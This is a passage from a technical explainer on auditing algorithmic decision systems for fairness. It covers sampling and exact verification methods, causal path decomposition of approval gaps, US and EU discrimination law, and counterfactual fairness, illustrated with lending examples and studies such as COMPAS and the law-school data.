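Those networks had only one or two hidden neurons, so Boetius and his co-authors also used MiniACSIncome, their census-based population model. They tested a network of ten neurons for equal treatment of men and women, and increased its input variables from one to eight. Trying every combination was fastest for up to three variables. Branch and bound was faster after that, and took less than half an hour with seven variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

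Increasing the size of the network had little effect on the running time. With four input variables, it was similar for networks of up to 10,000 neurons in one layer and for networks with ten layers of ten neurons. This may not hold for harder tasks, because the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one and may have learned equally simple rules. Still, for an auditor who wants an exact answer, the number of inputs is probably a bigger concern than the number of neurons, and a real application form can easily have more than eight fields.

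Other methods search for pairs of applicants who differ only in a protected attribute but receive different decisions. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), follows the branches that a network's calculation takes for one pair, then uses an SMT solver to find a pair that would take different branches. Finding no unequal pair proves that none exists only if the solver's formula represents the network exactly and the search covers every branch. Such a test needs no population model, but Rule 2 would pass despite its 11.6-point gap.

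Researchers have also moved from detecting unfairness to provably correcting it, as in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### Choosing a method

If the auditor can only submit applications and see the decisions, sampling is usually the only option. It also works for systems of any size, since its running time depends on how long each decision takes and how close the audit result is to the threshold. Exact methods suit small programs and small neural networks with open code, especially when the audit result is close to the threshold or someone else will want to check the proof.

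Sampling works with randomised decisions as long as each decision is independent of the others. The auditor should submit new applicants instead of repeating the same ones. Under Rule 1, submitting 100 applicants from each group ten times gives a margin of 6.9 points, while submitting 1,000 different applicants from each group gives 4.3. Exact methods can handle randomness only if the code specifies the probabilities, as it did for the decision tree that randomly overturned 15 per cent of low-salary decisions.

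Rate limits can make sampling slow. A one-point margin for Rule 1 requires 36,400 decisions across the two groups, which would take more than five weeks at 1,000 a day. But the lending example has only eight different applications, and the auditor already knows how common each one is. If the system returns its approval probabilities, the auditor can calculate the exact gap from eight queries. With a longer form, the auditor can save queries by storing the answer to each application and reusing it for duplicates, as long as the system always gives the same answer to the same application.

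Rare groups are easy to sample if the protected attribute comes first in the causal order, because the auditor can fix its value and draw everything else. If the group depends on variables further down, the auditor can draw complete applicants and discard those outside the group. VeriFair did this on FairSquare's problems and kept about one in five draws. For a group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population, finding 1,000 members would take about 500,000 draws. This is usually practical, because the auditor submits only the 1,000 to the system. Branch and bound doesn't need these extra draws, but its early bounds for a rare group may be too wide to be useful because it examines the most probable boxes first.

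An auditor without a population model can apply VeriFair to real applicants as they arrive, but an unfair system might operate for some time before the auditor detects it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees for such monitoring. With a pointwise guarantee, each report has a small chance of being wrong, so a monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point. With a uniform guarantee, there is a high probability that every report is correct. An auditor who intends to act on the first sign of unfairness needs the uniform guarantee. Neither guarantee is possible for the long-run approval rate if the system or its applicants can change arbitrarily, because past decisions cannot rule out future changes.

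## Splitting a gap into causal paths

In the lending example, three differences contribute to Rule 1's gap of 21.6 points. The rule takes ten points from everyone in group 1, members of group 1 have lower incomes than people of the same age in group 0, and group 1 is younger on average. To find out how much each difference contributes, the auditor can switch them on one at a time.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

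If the lender treated members of group 0 as members of group 1 while their incomes stayed the same, their approval rate would be the average of Ŷ(1, W(0)). This rate is a nested counterfactual because the decision is based on one value of the protected attribute while income keeps the value it has under the other.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) explains the idea with smoking. Smokers take in both nicotine and smoke, but a nicotine patch supplies only the nicotine, so it makes sense to ask what nicotine would do to someone with a non-smoker's lungs. Separating the paths is even easier with a program, since the auditor can change the group on an application without changing the income.

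Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use nested counterfactuals to define three effects that add up to the gap:

- The *direct effect* is the change in group 0's approval rate if the lender treated its members as group 1 and nothing else about them changed.
- The *indirect effect* is the further change if their incomes also became what they would have been in group 1.
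- The *spurious effect* is the difference that still remains between these people and the real members of group 1. Group membership doesn't cause it. In the lending example, it exists because the groups differ in age.

If the graph is right, one formula gives all the necessary approval rates from the tables:

Q(a_y, a_w, a_z) = Σ_z Σ_w P(Ŷ = 1 | a_y, z, w) × P(w | a_w, z) × P(z | a_z)

Here a_y is the group that the decision rule responds to, a_w is the group whose income table the auditor uses, and a_z is the group whose ages the auditor uses. When all three are equal, the formula gives that group's ordinary approval rate. Switching them from 0 to 1 in turn gives:

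| Decision responds to | Income table | Ages | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 0 | 46.8% | 56.8% |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 43.2% | 53.2% |

Under Rule 1, 10.0 points of the gap are direct, 8.0 run through income and 3.6 come from age. The income step lowers the share of people with high incomes from 72 to 52 per cent, and a high income is worth 40 points, so this step accounts for 8.0 points of the gap. Having fewer older applicants adds 2.0 points to the gap because the rule favours older people, and another 1.6 because older people tend to earn more.

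Rule 2 never sees the applicant's group, so its direct effect is zero. The other 11.6 points are the same as under Rule 1.

The auditor can confirm the ten direct points by changing the group on test applications, but the division of the other 11.6 points depends on the graph, which assumes that group membership affects income and that the two have no unrecorded common cause. If region of birth influenced both, for example, some of the 8.0 points would be spurious.

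A small gap can also hide large effects that cancel out. Nabi and Shpitser describe a hypothetical employer whose applicants may have a criminal conviction, a protected attribute in some US states. Almost all the men and almost none of the women have convictions, and the employer prefers men. It hires 5.95 per cent of applicants with convictions and 5.15 per cent of those without, a gap of only 0.8 points. But if convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5 per cent of people with one and 12.5 per cent of people without. The effect of a conviction is therefore −9.0 points, which the spurious effect of gender, +9.8 points, offsets.

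### When the order of switching matters

Rules 1 and 2 are additive, and so is the income table, so the auditor would get the same three figures in any order. This changes if the effects interact. Suppose a third rule approves applicants with probability 0.3 + 0.4W + 0.1Z − 0.2AW. A high income is then worth 40 points to a member of group 0 but only 20 to a member of group 1. The gap is 21.2 points, and its parts depend on the order of switching:

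| Order of switching | Direct | Through income | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, income, age | 14.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Income, decision, age | 10.4 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Age, income, decision | 9.6 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Average of all six orders | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The direct effect is largest when the auditor switches the decision first, because the penalty is then applied to group 0's higher incomes. If the auditor switches it last, the penalty is applied to group 1's actual incomes. This second figure, 9.6 points, is the relevant one if someone in group 1 complains about the rule, because it is how much their group's approval rate would rise if the lender removed the penalty.

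Averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a total among contributors. This avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but the average of 12.0 points doesn't correspond to any one change the lender could make. It seems better to report the range, or to choose the order that fits the complaint.

### Choosing which paths count

Three effects may be too few to separate fair paths from unfair ones. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm whose hiring decisions depend on gender directly, on how many children an applicant has, and on a strength test. Most people would object to penalising women for having children but accept a strength test for this job, though perhaps not for an accounting job. The number of children and strength are both mediators, so the ordinary indirect effect combines an unfair path with a fair one.

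A path-specific effect separates the contributions of different causal paths to a gap. The auditor sets gender to one value along the chosen paths and to the other value along the rest, then compares the result with a baseline that uses that other value along every path. Zhang, Wu and Wu linked discrimination to path-specific effects in 2017, working directly with probability tables. Nabi and Shpitser criticise this approach because it doesn't scale to data with many variables. They also object that it corrects the training data but not the records of new applicants, who still come from the unfair world.

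Nabi and Shpitser instead look for the distribution closest to the observed one in which the unfair effect lies within chosen limits, and make predictions from that. They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. Without any constraint, being African-American multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. They limited this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05:

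| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| Direct effect constrained | 66.4% |
| Race deleted from the inputs | 64.0% |

They also approximated the COMPAS score and found that the direct effect of race multiplied the odds of a high-risk score by 2.1. They called the COMPAS model "severely discriminatory", but they also say that COMPAS doesn't use race as an input. The effect must therefore run through inputs missing from their graph, which could include the family history and social status that COMPAS records. The figure of 2.1 does not show whether those inputs are acceptable.

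One analysis of the Adult census data treated the direct route from sex to income and the routes through marital status as unfair. Together, these routes multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16 in favour of men. Closing them reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent. Deleting sex from the inputs left accuracy at 82 per cent but kept the routes through marital status open.

Part of that ten-point loss comes from the method. Nabi and Shpitser remove the unfair information in marital status by ignoring each person's marital status, education and work, and averaging over the values these might have had. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), Silvia Chiappa instead corrects such variables and keeps using them.

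Suppose that people of a certain age earn £50,000 on average in group 0 and £40,000 in group 1, and that the auditor considers this difference unfair. An applicant from group 1 earns £47,000, which is £7,000 more than the group's average. Chiappa's method replaces the applicant's income with £57,000, which preserves the extra £7,000 and removes only the group's disadvantage. Chiappa tested the method on Berkeley admissions data altered to favour men, treating the effect of gender through department choice as fair. The method removed the unfair influence without much loss of accuracy.

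The correction relies on an accurate model. If the income difference between the groups grew with age and the model ignored this, the leftover £7,000 would depend on the applicant's group, and so would the corrected income. Chiappa therefore adds a training penalty that pushes these leftover terms towards the same distribution in both groups.

### Path effects that the tables do not determine

Some path-specific effects cannot be calculated even if the auditor knows every table exactly. Suppose race affects education, education affects income, and a lender approves only applicants who have both a degree and a high income. The auditor accepts the lender's direct use of education but objects to education's influence through income. So the auditor wants to measure the effect along race → education → decision, excluding the effect along race → education → income → decision.

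This would require education to have two values at once. The decision has to respond to the education a person would have had in group 1, while income responds to the education the same person would have had in group 0. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) describes this problem, which is called a recanting witness because education gives conflicting evidence about the person's group. The paper states that in a model with independent noise terms, a path-specific effect is identified if and only if there is no recanting witness.

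To see how much this can matter, suppose 60 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1 have degrees, and 80 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of other people have high incomes. The lender then approves 48 per cent of group 0 and 32 per cent of group 1. Two structural causal models fit these tables:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a degree in either group | 40% | 0% |
| Would have a degree only in group 0 | 20% | 60% |
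| Would have a degree only in group 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Would not have a degree in either group | 40% | 0% |
| Approval rate along the chosen path | 32% | 8% |
| Path-specific effect | −16 points | −40 points |

In Model 1, everyone who would have a degree in group 1 would also have one in group 0, so 80 per cent of them have high incomes. In Model 2, none of them would have a degree in group 0, so only 20 per cent have high incomes. Model 2 is far-fetched, but no amount of data of this kind could rule it out. The auditor can only conclude that the effect is between −16 and −40 points.

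The auditor can avoid this difficulty by measuring the whole effect that passes through education, including its effect on income. Switching education changes approval from 48 to 32 per cent in both models. The auditor can also test the program by adding a degree to an application without changing the income. This makes no difference to people with low incomes and guarantees approval for people with high incomes. The result comes from the lender's rule, so it doesn't depend on how race affects education.

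Hidden common causes can also prevent identification. Zhang, Wu and Wu dealt with unidentified effects by deleting paths from the graph until the effects could be calculated. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success" and recommend measuring the hidden variable if possible. Otherwise, the auditor can calculate bounds or use a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identified. The combined effect is an upper limit on the unwanted effect only if all the paths work in the same direction.

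### The legal reading

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people worse because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (using an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage). *Causal Fairness Analysis* connects disparate treatment with direct effects, and disparate impact with indirect and spurious ones. Case law gives some support to the connection with direct effects. In 1996 a US appeals court described the central question in employment discrimination as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser point out that this is almost the definition of a direct effect.

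A practice with a disparate impact may still be lawful if it is a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim represent this by classifying each path as permitted or forbidden. The effect along a forbidden path must be zero, while the effect along a permitted path must match that path's effect on the real outcome. Suppose the lender used a score to predict repayment, and a high income raised the score by 40 points but the true chance of repayment by only 25. The path through income would then contribute 8 points to the gap in scores between the groups, but only 5 to the gap in repayment. Even if the law permitted the use of income, the lender would be giving it too much weight.

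In Chiappa and Isaac's account, demographic parity suits a case where every path is forbidden, and calibration suits a case where every path is permitted. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the two criteria as ends of a spectrum, with other choices of permitted paths in between.

Legal categories match causal effects only approximately. Disparate treatment usually requires intent, which does not appear in a causal graph. A lender that rejects certain postcodes to keep out an ethnic group is engaging in disparate treatment, but the effect is indirect. The same problem arises in European law. In the 2015 CHEZ case, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons connected with ethnic origin, even though it affected everyone in the district.

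In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity, but does not have to show that race caused anything. In the lending example, the practice might be considering income under Rule 2. Without it, the gap would shrink from 11.6 to 2.0 points, so the practice accounts for 9.6 points. Only 8.0 of those points are the indirect effect. The other 1.6 come from the lower incomes of younger applicants and count as spurious. An auditor preparing evidence for a disparate-impact case should therefore rerun the system without the practice, as well as splitting the gap.

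Finally, a practice that serves a business necessity can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same purpose, so the lender's alternatives matter as well as the causal path.

### Disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU

US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In June 2026 the Transportation Department said it was rescinding the disparate-impact part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August.

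The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees much of US lending, has eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This was the second such lawsuit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

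Agencies can change their own regulations and priorities but cannot repeal a statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, has expressly allowed disparate-impact claims since 1991, and private plaintiffs can bring them. For now, a federal agency would probably be much more interested in Rule 1's direct effect of ten points than in Rule 2's 11.6-point gap.

The EU's equality directives themselves prohibit indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For race and ethnic origin, this prohibition covers services such as credit as well as employment. A European lender using Rule 2 might therefore have to justify its reliance on income. The ban on direct discrimination on these grounds has very few exceptions.

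*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) suggests that experts should sort mediators into explaining variables, which can justify a disparity, and proxies, which cannot. In its hiring example, a record of community service is an explaining variable and a home address is a proxy. The paper adds that one explaining variable is enough to justify a path with several mediators. This seems too generous, because if segregation determined where people lived, and their address determined which school they attended, an employer could justify the whole path by pointing to education.

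### Software

Several programs now carry out these calculations. *Causal Fairness Analysis* comes with an R package called faircause. Berarducci and colleagues released another program, FairMind, in April 2026. The user supplies a dataset and the role of each variable. FairMind fits a Bayesian network after adding one to each count, calculates the effects, and passes them to a language model, which writes a report without needing anyone's personal data. When the researchers gave a language model 395 student records without the calculated effects, it produced the wrong total effect and an incorrect conclusion about the mediator.

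FairMind averages over the ages of all applicants instead of those in one group. This makes no difference for Rules 1 and 2, but under Rule 3 its direct effect would be 14.0 points instead of 14.4. When there are several mediators, FairMind adds them in causal order and counts the effect each one has through later mediators as part of its contribution, which avoids the recanting witness problem. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter if the model is linear and the mediators are independent given the attribute and confounders.

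If an attribute has more than two values, FairMind can average the effects over pairs of values. In one analysis of race and income, the effects for individual pairs ranged from −12.6 to +9.5 points but averaged only 0.6, because positive and negative effects offset each other. An auditor who reported only the average would miss these large differences between pairs.

Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, presents a Python package from Amazon that averages the two directions of switching for direct and indirect effects. Mahajan fitted simple models to two familiar datasets and split the gaps in their predictions:

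| Dataset and comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 32.6 points | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Mahajan interprets the direct part as the result of simply being a woman or being Black. This interpretation is too strong, because the direct part also includes the effects of any mediators missing from the graph.

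The package can also split differences in error rates, but only by leaving out the mediators. On the Adult data, the model without mediators predicted a low income for everyone, which made the analysis useless.

### The cost of closing a path

A lender who has to stop using a path may make worse predictions. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures the cost as a path-specific excess loss, which is the increase in prediction error when the best possible predictor has to close one more path:

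excess loss = error with the path closed − error with the path open

Both predictors must also keep any previously closed paths closed. The excess loss from closing a path can therefore depend on which others are already closed, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over all six orders of closing the paths, as in the table for the third lending rule. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the excess loss to find which path gives the most fairness for a given loss of accuracy.

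In census data on salaries, removing the indirect effect of gender reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect gave the best trade-off, with a substantial reduction in the gap for a small loss of accuracy. In the COMPAS data, the direct effect of race hardly mattered. Accuracy there was the probability that the score ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Closing the indirect path lowered accuracy by about 12 per cent and the racial gap by five points. Closing the spurious path lowered accuracy by 6 per cent and the gap by three points, which was a slightly smaller loss of accuracy per point.

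Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Other researchers have found that fairness barely reduces accuracy, but they often defined fairness as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor would satisfy automatically. Closing a causal path is a stricter requirement because it can prevent a system from using information that predicts the outcome.

The calculation assumes that the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict. If policing distorts the COMPAS record of reoffending, a predictor that stopped reproducing the distortion would seem less accurate, even if it predicted people's actual conduct better. This matters in court because some rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have accepted that a practice can be justified by the accuracy that would be lost without it.

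### Does labelling paths only move the moral dispute?

Someone has to decide which paths are fair, because this cannot be determined from the data alone. Nabi and Shpitser say the choice depends on the domain, while Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to social consensus and the law. A critic could reply that this only replaces the dispute about whether the lender is fair with one about whether the path through income is fair.

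That is partly true, but the new dispute is narrower. Here is the unfair part of each rule's gap under different moral views:

| Paths the auditor accepts | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 points | 11.6 points |
| Age only | 18.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Income only | 13.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Income and age | 10.0 points | 0 |

Anyone who rejects the direct path will object to Rule 1, whatever they think about income. For Rule 2, they can see that income is the main issue and how much of the gap depends on it. People who accept age but reject income also have to decide how to treat the 1.6 points that age contributes through income, which they might otherwise overlook.

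The labels can still be too crude. Perhaps half of the eight points that run through income come from employers discriminating against group 1, and the other half from its members choosing shorter hours. It would then be wrong to accept or reject the whole path. The auditor could add employers' decisions and working hours to the graph, but if one affects the other, the effect of interest may no longer be identified. Even a perfect split would not determine whether a lender should compensate for discrimination by employers.

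## Testing individual cases with counterfactual fairness

Rule 2 lowers group 1's approval rate by eight points because group membership affects income. That is an average, so an individual applicant may have lost far more, or nothing. To find out, the auditor has to estimate what the lender would have decided if the same person had belonged to the other group.

### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this comparison into a fairness criterion. Write X for everything in a person's record except the protected attribute A, and Ŷ(a′) for the decision the person would have received in group a′. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every pair of groups a and a′, and every possible decision y,

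P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern the same person, who really belongs to group a and has the record x. The criterion compares probabilities, so a lender passes if it decides every application by tossing a coin, even though the coin might have landed differently in the other world.

The calculation needs a structural causal model and takes three steps:

1. Use the person's record to infer their noise terms.
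2. Change the protected attribute.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, including the decision, with the same noise terms.

The group 1 applicant from the example of Chiappa's method earned £47,000, when the average was £40,000 in her group and £50,000 in group 0. If income is the group's average plus a noise term U, her U is £7,000, and she would have earned £57,000 in group 0. A lender that approved only people who earned at least £50,000 would fail the test, because it would reject her but would have approved her in group 0. A rule that approved anyone with a U of at least £5,000 would pass, because U stays the same when the group changes.

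Kusner and his co-authors prove that a rule always passes if it uses only non-descendants of the attribute, meaning variables that can't be reached from it by following the arrows. Step 3 doesn't change these variables, so the decision can't change either. In the lending example, age and the noise terms are non-descendants of group membership, but income is a descendant. A rule that uses a descendant can pass only if the attribute's influence cancels out.

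### The red car and the flipped record

Kusner and colleagues give an example of such cancelling. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges people of that race, even though it doesn't use race to set prices.

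For example, suppose a driver's aggression, U, has a variance of 1, and race, A, is 1 for half the drivers and 0 for the rest. The preference for red cars is X = 2A + U, and the expected cost of accidents is Y = 3U. An insurer that uses linear regression to predict Y from X alone will charge 1.5X plus a constant. One that uses both X and A will charge 3X − 6A, which equals 3U. The second insurer has to use race to remove its influence from the price.

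The two prices also show how counterfactual fairness differs from a simpler test, in which the auditor flips the race entry in the record and leaves everything else as it is. For a driver in group 1, the results are:

| Price | Race entry flipped, car preference unchanged | Driver had belonged to group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5X plus a constant | No change | Falls by 3 |
| 3X − 6A | Rises by 6 | No change |

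The unfair price passes the flip test and the fair one fails it. Changing A while holding X fixed compares this driver with a different, more aggressive driver from the other group.

The insurer's second regression is fair only because race doesn't affect accidents. In another of the paper's examples, a university predicts success after graduation, and discrimination by gender affects both students' marks and their later success. A regression that uses gender and marks would reproduce the discrimination in its predictions, so it would not be counterfactually fair.

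The flip test can still show whether a system uses an attribute directly, as Rule 1 does and Rule 2 does not, and it needs no causal model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that scores job applicants. The method neutralises the proxies for protected attributes in an application and measures how the score changes, so the auditor only needs to be able to query the software. The paper presents the method as narrower than counterfactual fairness, since it tests only whether the software's own use of those proxies changed a particular decision. If an applicant's group has lower incomes, the method would not reveal that disadvantage unless the auditor counted income as a proxy.

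### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried out their criterion on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. A fair prediction can rest on three levels of assumption, each stronger than the last:

- *Level 1* uses only recorded variables that race and sex do not affect. The researchers believed that race and sex influenced both earlier grades and LSAT scores, so they had nothing left to use.
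- *Level 2* adds a hidden variable. They assumed that a student's knowledge, which is independent of race and sex, affects earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. They estimated it for each student and predicted from the estimate.
- *Level 3* treats each variable as a function of its causes plus an error term. They predicted earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, and used whatever was left over as inputs.

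They fitted the models to 80 per cent of the students and measured the errors on the rest:

| Model | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All variables | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | 0.929 |

Counterfactual fairness therefore increased the error by 5 to 6 per cent. To check the two ordinary models, the researchers assumed the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but less for the model that did not use race and sex as inputs. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted Level 2 model gave sex almost no influence on grades or test scores.

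All of this assumes that the causal models are right. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the exercise and checked whether the inferred noise terms were independent of race and sex, as the models require. They found no sign of dependence at Level 2. At Level 3, the parts of the LSAT scores left after subtracting the average effects of race and sex still differed between groups, and the probability of so large a difference by chance was about 3 in 10¹⁸. Some of Level 3's advantage in accuracy may come from this remaining information about race and sex.

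### What the tables allow

Consider an older applicant from group 1 with a low income. Rule 2 approves her with probability 0.4. In group 0 she would still have been older, but her income might have been high, and the rule would then have approved her with probability 0.8. If q is the chance that she would have had a high income in group 0, then

approval probability in group 0 = 0.4 + 0.4q

According to the tables, 80 per cent of older people in group 0 have high incomes, and 60 per cent of those in group 1. If group and income have no hidden common cause, we can read these figures as describing the same people in two situations. Of every 100 older people, 80 would have high incomes in group 0 and 60 would in group 1. But nobody lives in both situations, so no data can show how the 80 and the 60 overlap. The possible values of q follow in four steps:

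1. Out of 100 older people, 40 would have low incomes in group 1. The applicant is one of these.
2. Only 20 would have low incomes in group 0.
3. At one extreme, all 20 are among the 40. The other 20 of the 40 would then have high incomes in group 0, and q is 20/40, or 50 per cent.
4. At the other extreme, none of the 20 is among the 40, which is possible because 20 and 40 add up to less than 100. All 40 would then have high incomes in group 0, and q is 100 per cent.

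In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a high income in the two groups, q lies between (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁) and p₀/(1 − p₁), and always between zero and one.

Rule 2 would therefore have approved the applicant with a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 if she had belonged to group 0, so it fails the test by 20 to 40 percentage points. Rule 1 approves her with a probability of 0.3, so it fails by 30 to 50 points. The auditor can be sure that both rules fail, but can't determine the exact size of either gap.

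The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant in group 1 gives these results for Rule 2:

| Applicant | Actual approval probability | Probability in group 0 | Loss from belonging to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, low income | 30% | 43–70% | 13 to 40 points |
| Younger, high income | 70% | 30–70% | −40 to 0 points |
| Older, low income | 40% | 60–80% | 20 to 40 points |
| Older, high income | 80% | 67–80% | −13 to 0 points |

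A negative loss means that the applicant benefits from belonging to group 1. If people on low incomes lose more, people on high incomes must gain more, because the average loss is eight points in every case. The tables determine the average loss but not how it is distributed among applicants. Kusner and his co-authors reject criteria based on average effects because a rule could pass them while harming half the population and favouring the other half.

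To get a single answer, the auditor needs an assumption about individuals, such as monotonicity, which means that nobody would have a lower income in group 0 than in group 1. Everyone who would have a low income in group 0 would then also have one in group 1, as in step 3, so q is 50 per cent and the applicant's loss is exactly 20 points. Applicants with high incomes lose nothing. Monotonicity is plausible if belonging to group 1 can only lower a person's income, but it would be wrong if some members earned more because of it, for example through jobs in family businesses. Data could never confirm monotonicity, but could refute it by showing an age group in which high incomes were more common in group 1 than in group 0.

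An explicit structural model also gives a single answer. Suppose each person has a noise term U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and has a high income if U is below the probability in the table. The older applicant has a low income in group 1, so her U is above 0.6. In group 0 she would have a high income if her U were below 0.8, which is true for half of the range from 0.6 to 1. So q is 50 per cent, and she again loses 20 points. If each person instead has two independent noise terms, one for each group, her income in group 0 doesn't depend on her low income in group 1. Then q is 80 per cent, and she loses 32 points.

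Both models reproduce the tables exactly. Kusner and his co-authors acknowledge that structural equations generally cannot be tested, even when researchers can experiment on every variable, and advise treating them as provisional conjectures. When an applicant's case depends on the size of the loss, the auditor should probably report the whole range.

### Bounds for larger graphs

The lending example has one mediator and no hidden causes of income. For more complicated graphs, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a computer search through the structural causal models that fit the data.

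Rho and her co-authors prove that a limited number of values is enough for each hidden variable if the recorded variables have finitely many values. Without this limit, the search would be hopeless, because a hidden variable could in principle have infinitely many values. To calculate how many values a hidden variable needs, the auditor takes all the recorded variables connected to it through chains of shared hidden causes, includes their direct causes, multiplies together the number of values each one has, and adds one. If this gives four yes-or-no variables, the hidden variable needs 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values.

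The program starts with random structural equations and then repeats three steps:

1. It assigns each person in the data a hidden value that could have produced their record.
2. It adjusts the equations and the probabilities of the hidden values to match these assignments.
3. It calculates the fairness measure in the resulting model.

In their main study, the researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000, and reported the range of the middle 95 per cent of results. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

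These 95 per cent ranges leave out the most extreme models, whereas no model that fits the tables can exceed the bounds of 20 and 40 points in the lending example. Which models count as extreme depends on the program's starting assumptions, and collecting more data would not remove this dependence. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

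They applied the method to COMPAS scores, with two values for each variable. They counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The effects on the chance of a high score, in percentage points, were:

| Change | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from any other to African-American | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age, from under 30 to over 30 | −23.5 to 0.1 | About −10 to 10 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
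| Sex, from female to male | 0 | −5.8 to 17.4 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

COMPAS passes counterfactual fairness for race in the analysis by Rho and her co-authors, but only because their graph contains no causal path from race to the score. The whole racial gap of 25.4 points therefore has to be spurious. They obtained the graph from a search algorithm and their own background knowledge. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for the same data, race can affect prior offences and the degree of the charge, so the same score could fail. Rho and her co-authors still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because an algorithm can use information associated with race, such as a defendant's postcode. That is a reasonable view, but it means that passing the test is little evidence that COMPAS treats Black defendants fairly.

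For age and sex, they also estimated counterfactual effects for defendants with particular records:

| Defendant and change | Prior offences | Charge | Effect on chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, had they been over 30 | More than two | Misdemeanour | 2.9 to 36.7 points |
| Under 30, had they been over 30 | More than two | Felony | 1.2 to 25.4 points |
| Woman, had she been a man | Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 7.9 to 47.4 points |
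| Woman, had she been a man | Two or fewer | Felony | −6.3 to 31.0 points |
| Woman, had she been a man | More than two | Misdemeanour | −35.6 to 6.6 points |
| Woman, had she been a man | More than two | Felony | −40.8 to −2.0 points |

The results for sex suggest that a woman with a short record would have a higher score if she were a man, while a woman with a long record would have a lower one. An average over all women could hide both effects.

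The results for age are harder to interpret. The direct effect of being older is mostly negative, but the counterfactual effect on young defendants with long records is positive. Rho and her co-authors point out that the two effects measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. But the program failed to converge for young defendants with short records, and an auditor would want to understand why the sign changes before relying on either result.

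### Is it only demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness needs untestable assumptions, so it should offer something that simpler criteria do not. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that it is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which requires no causal model.

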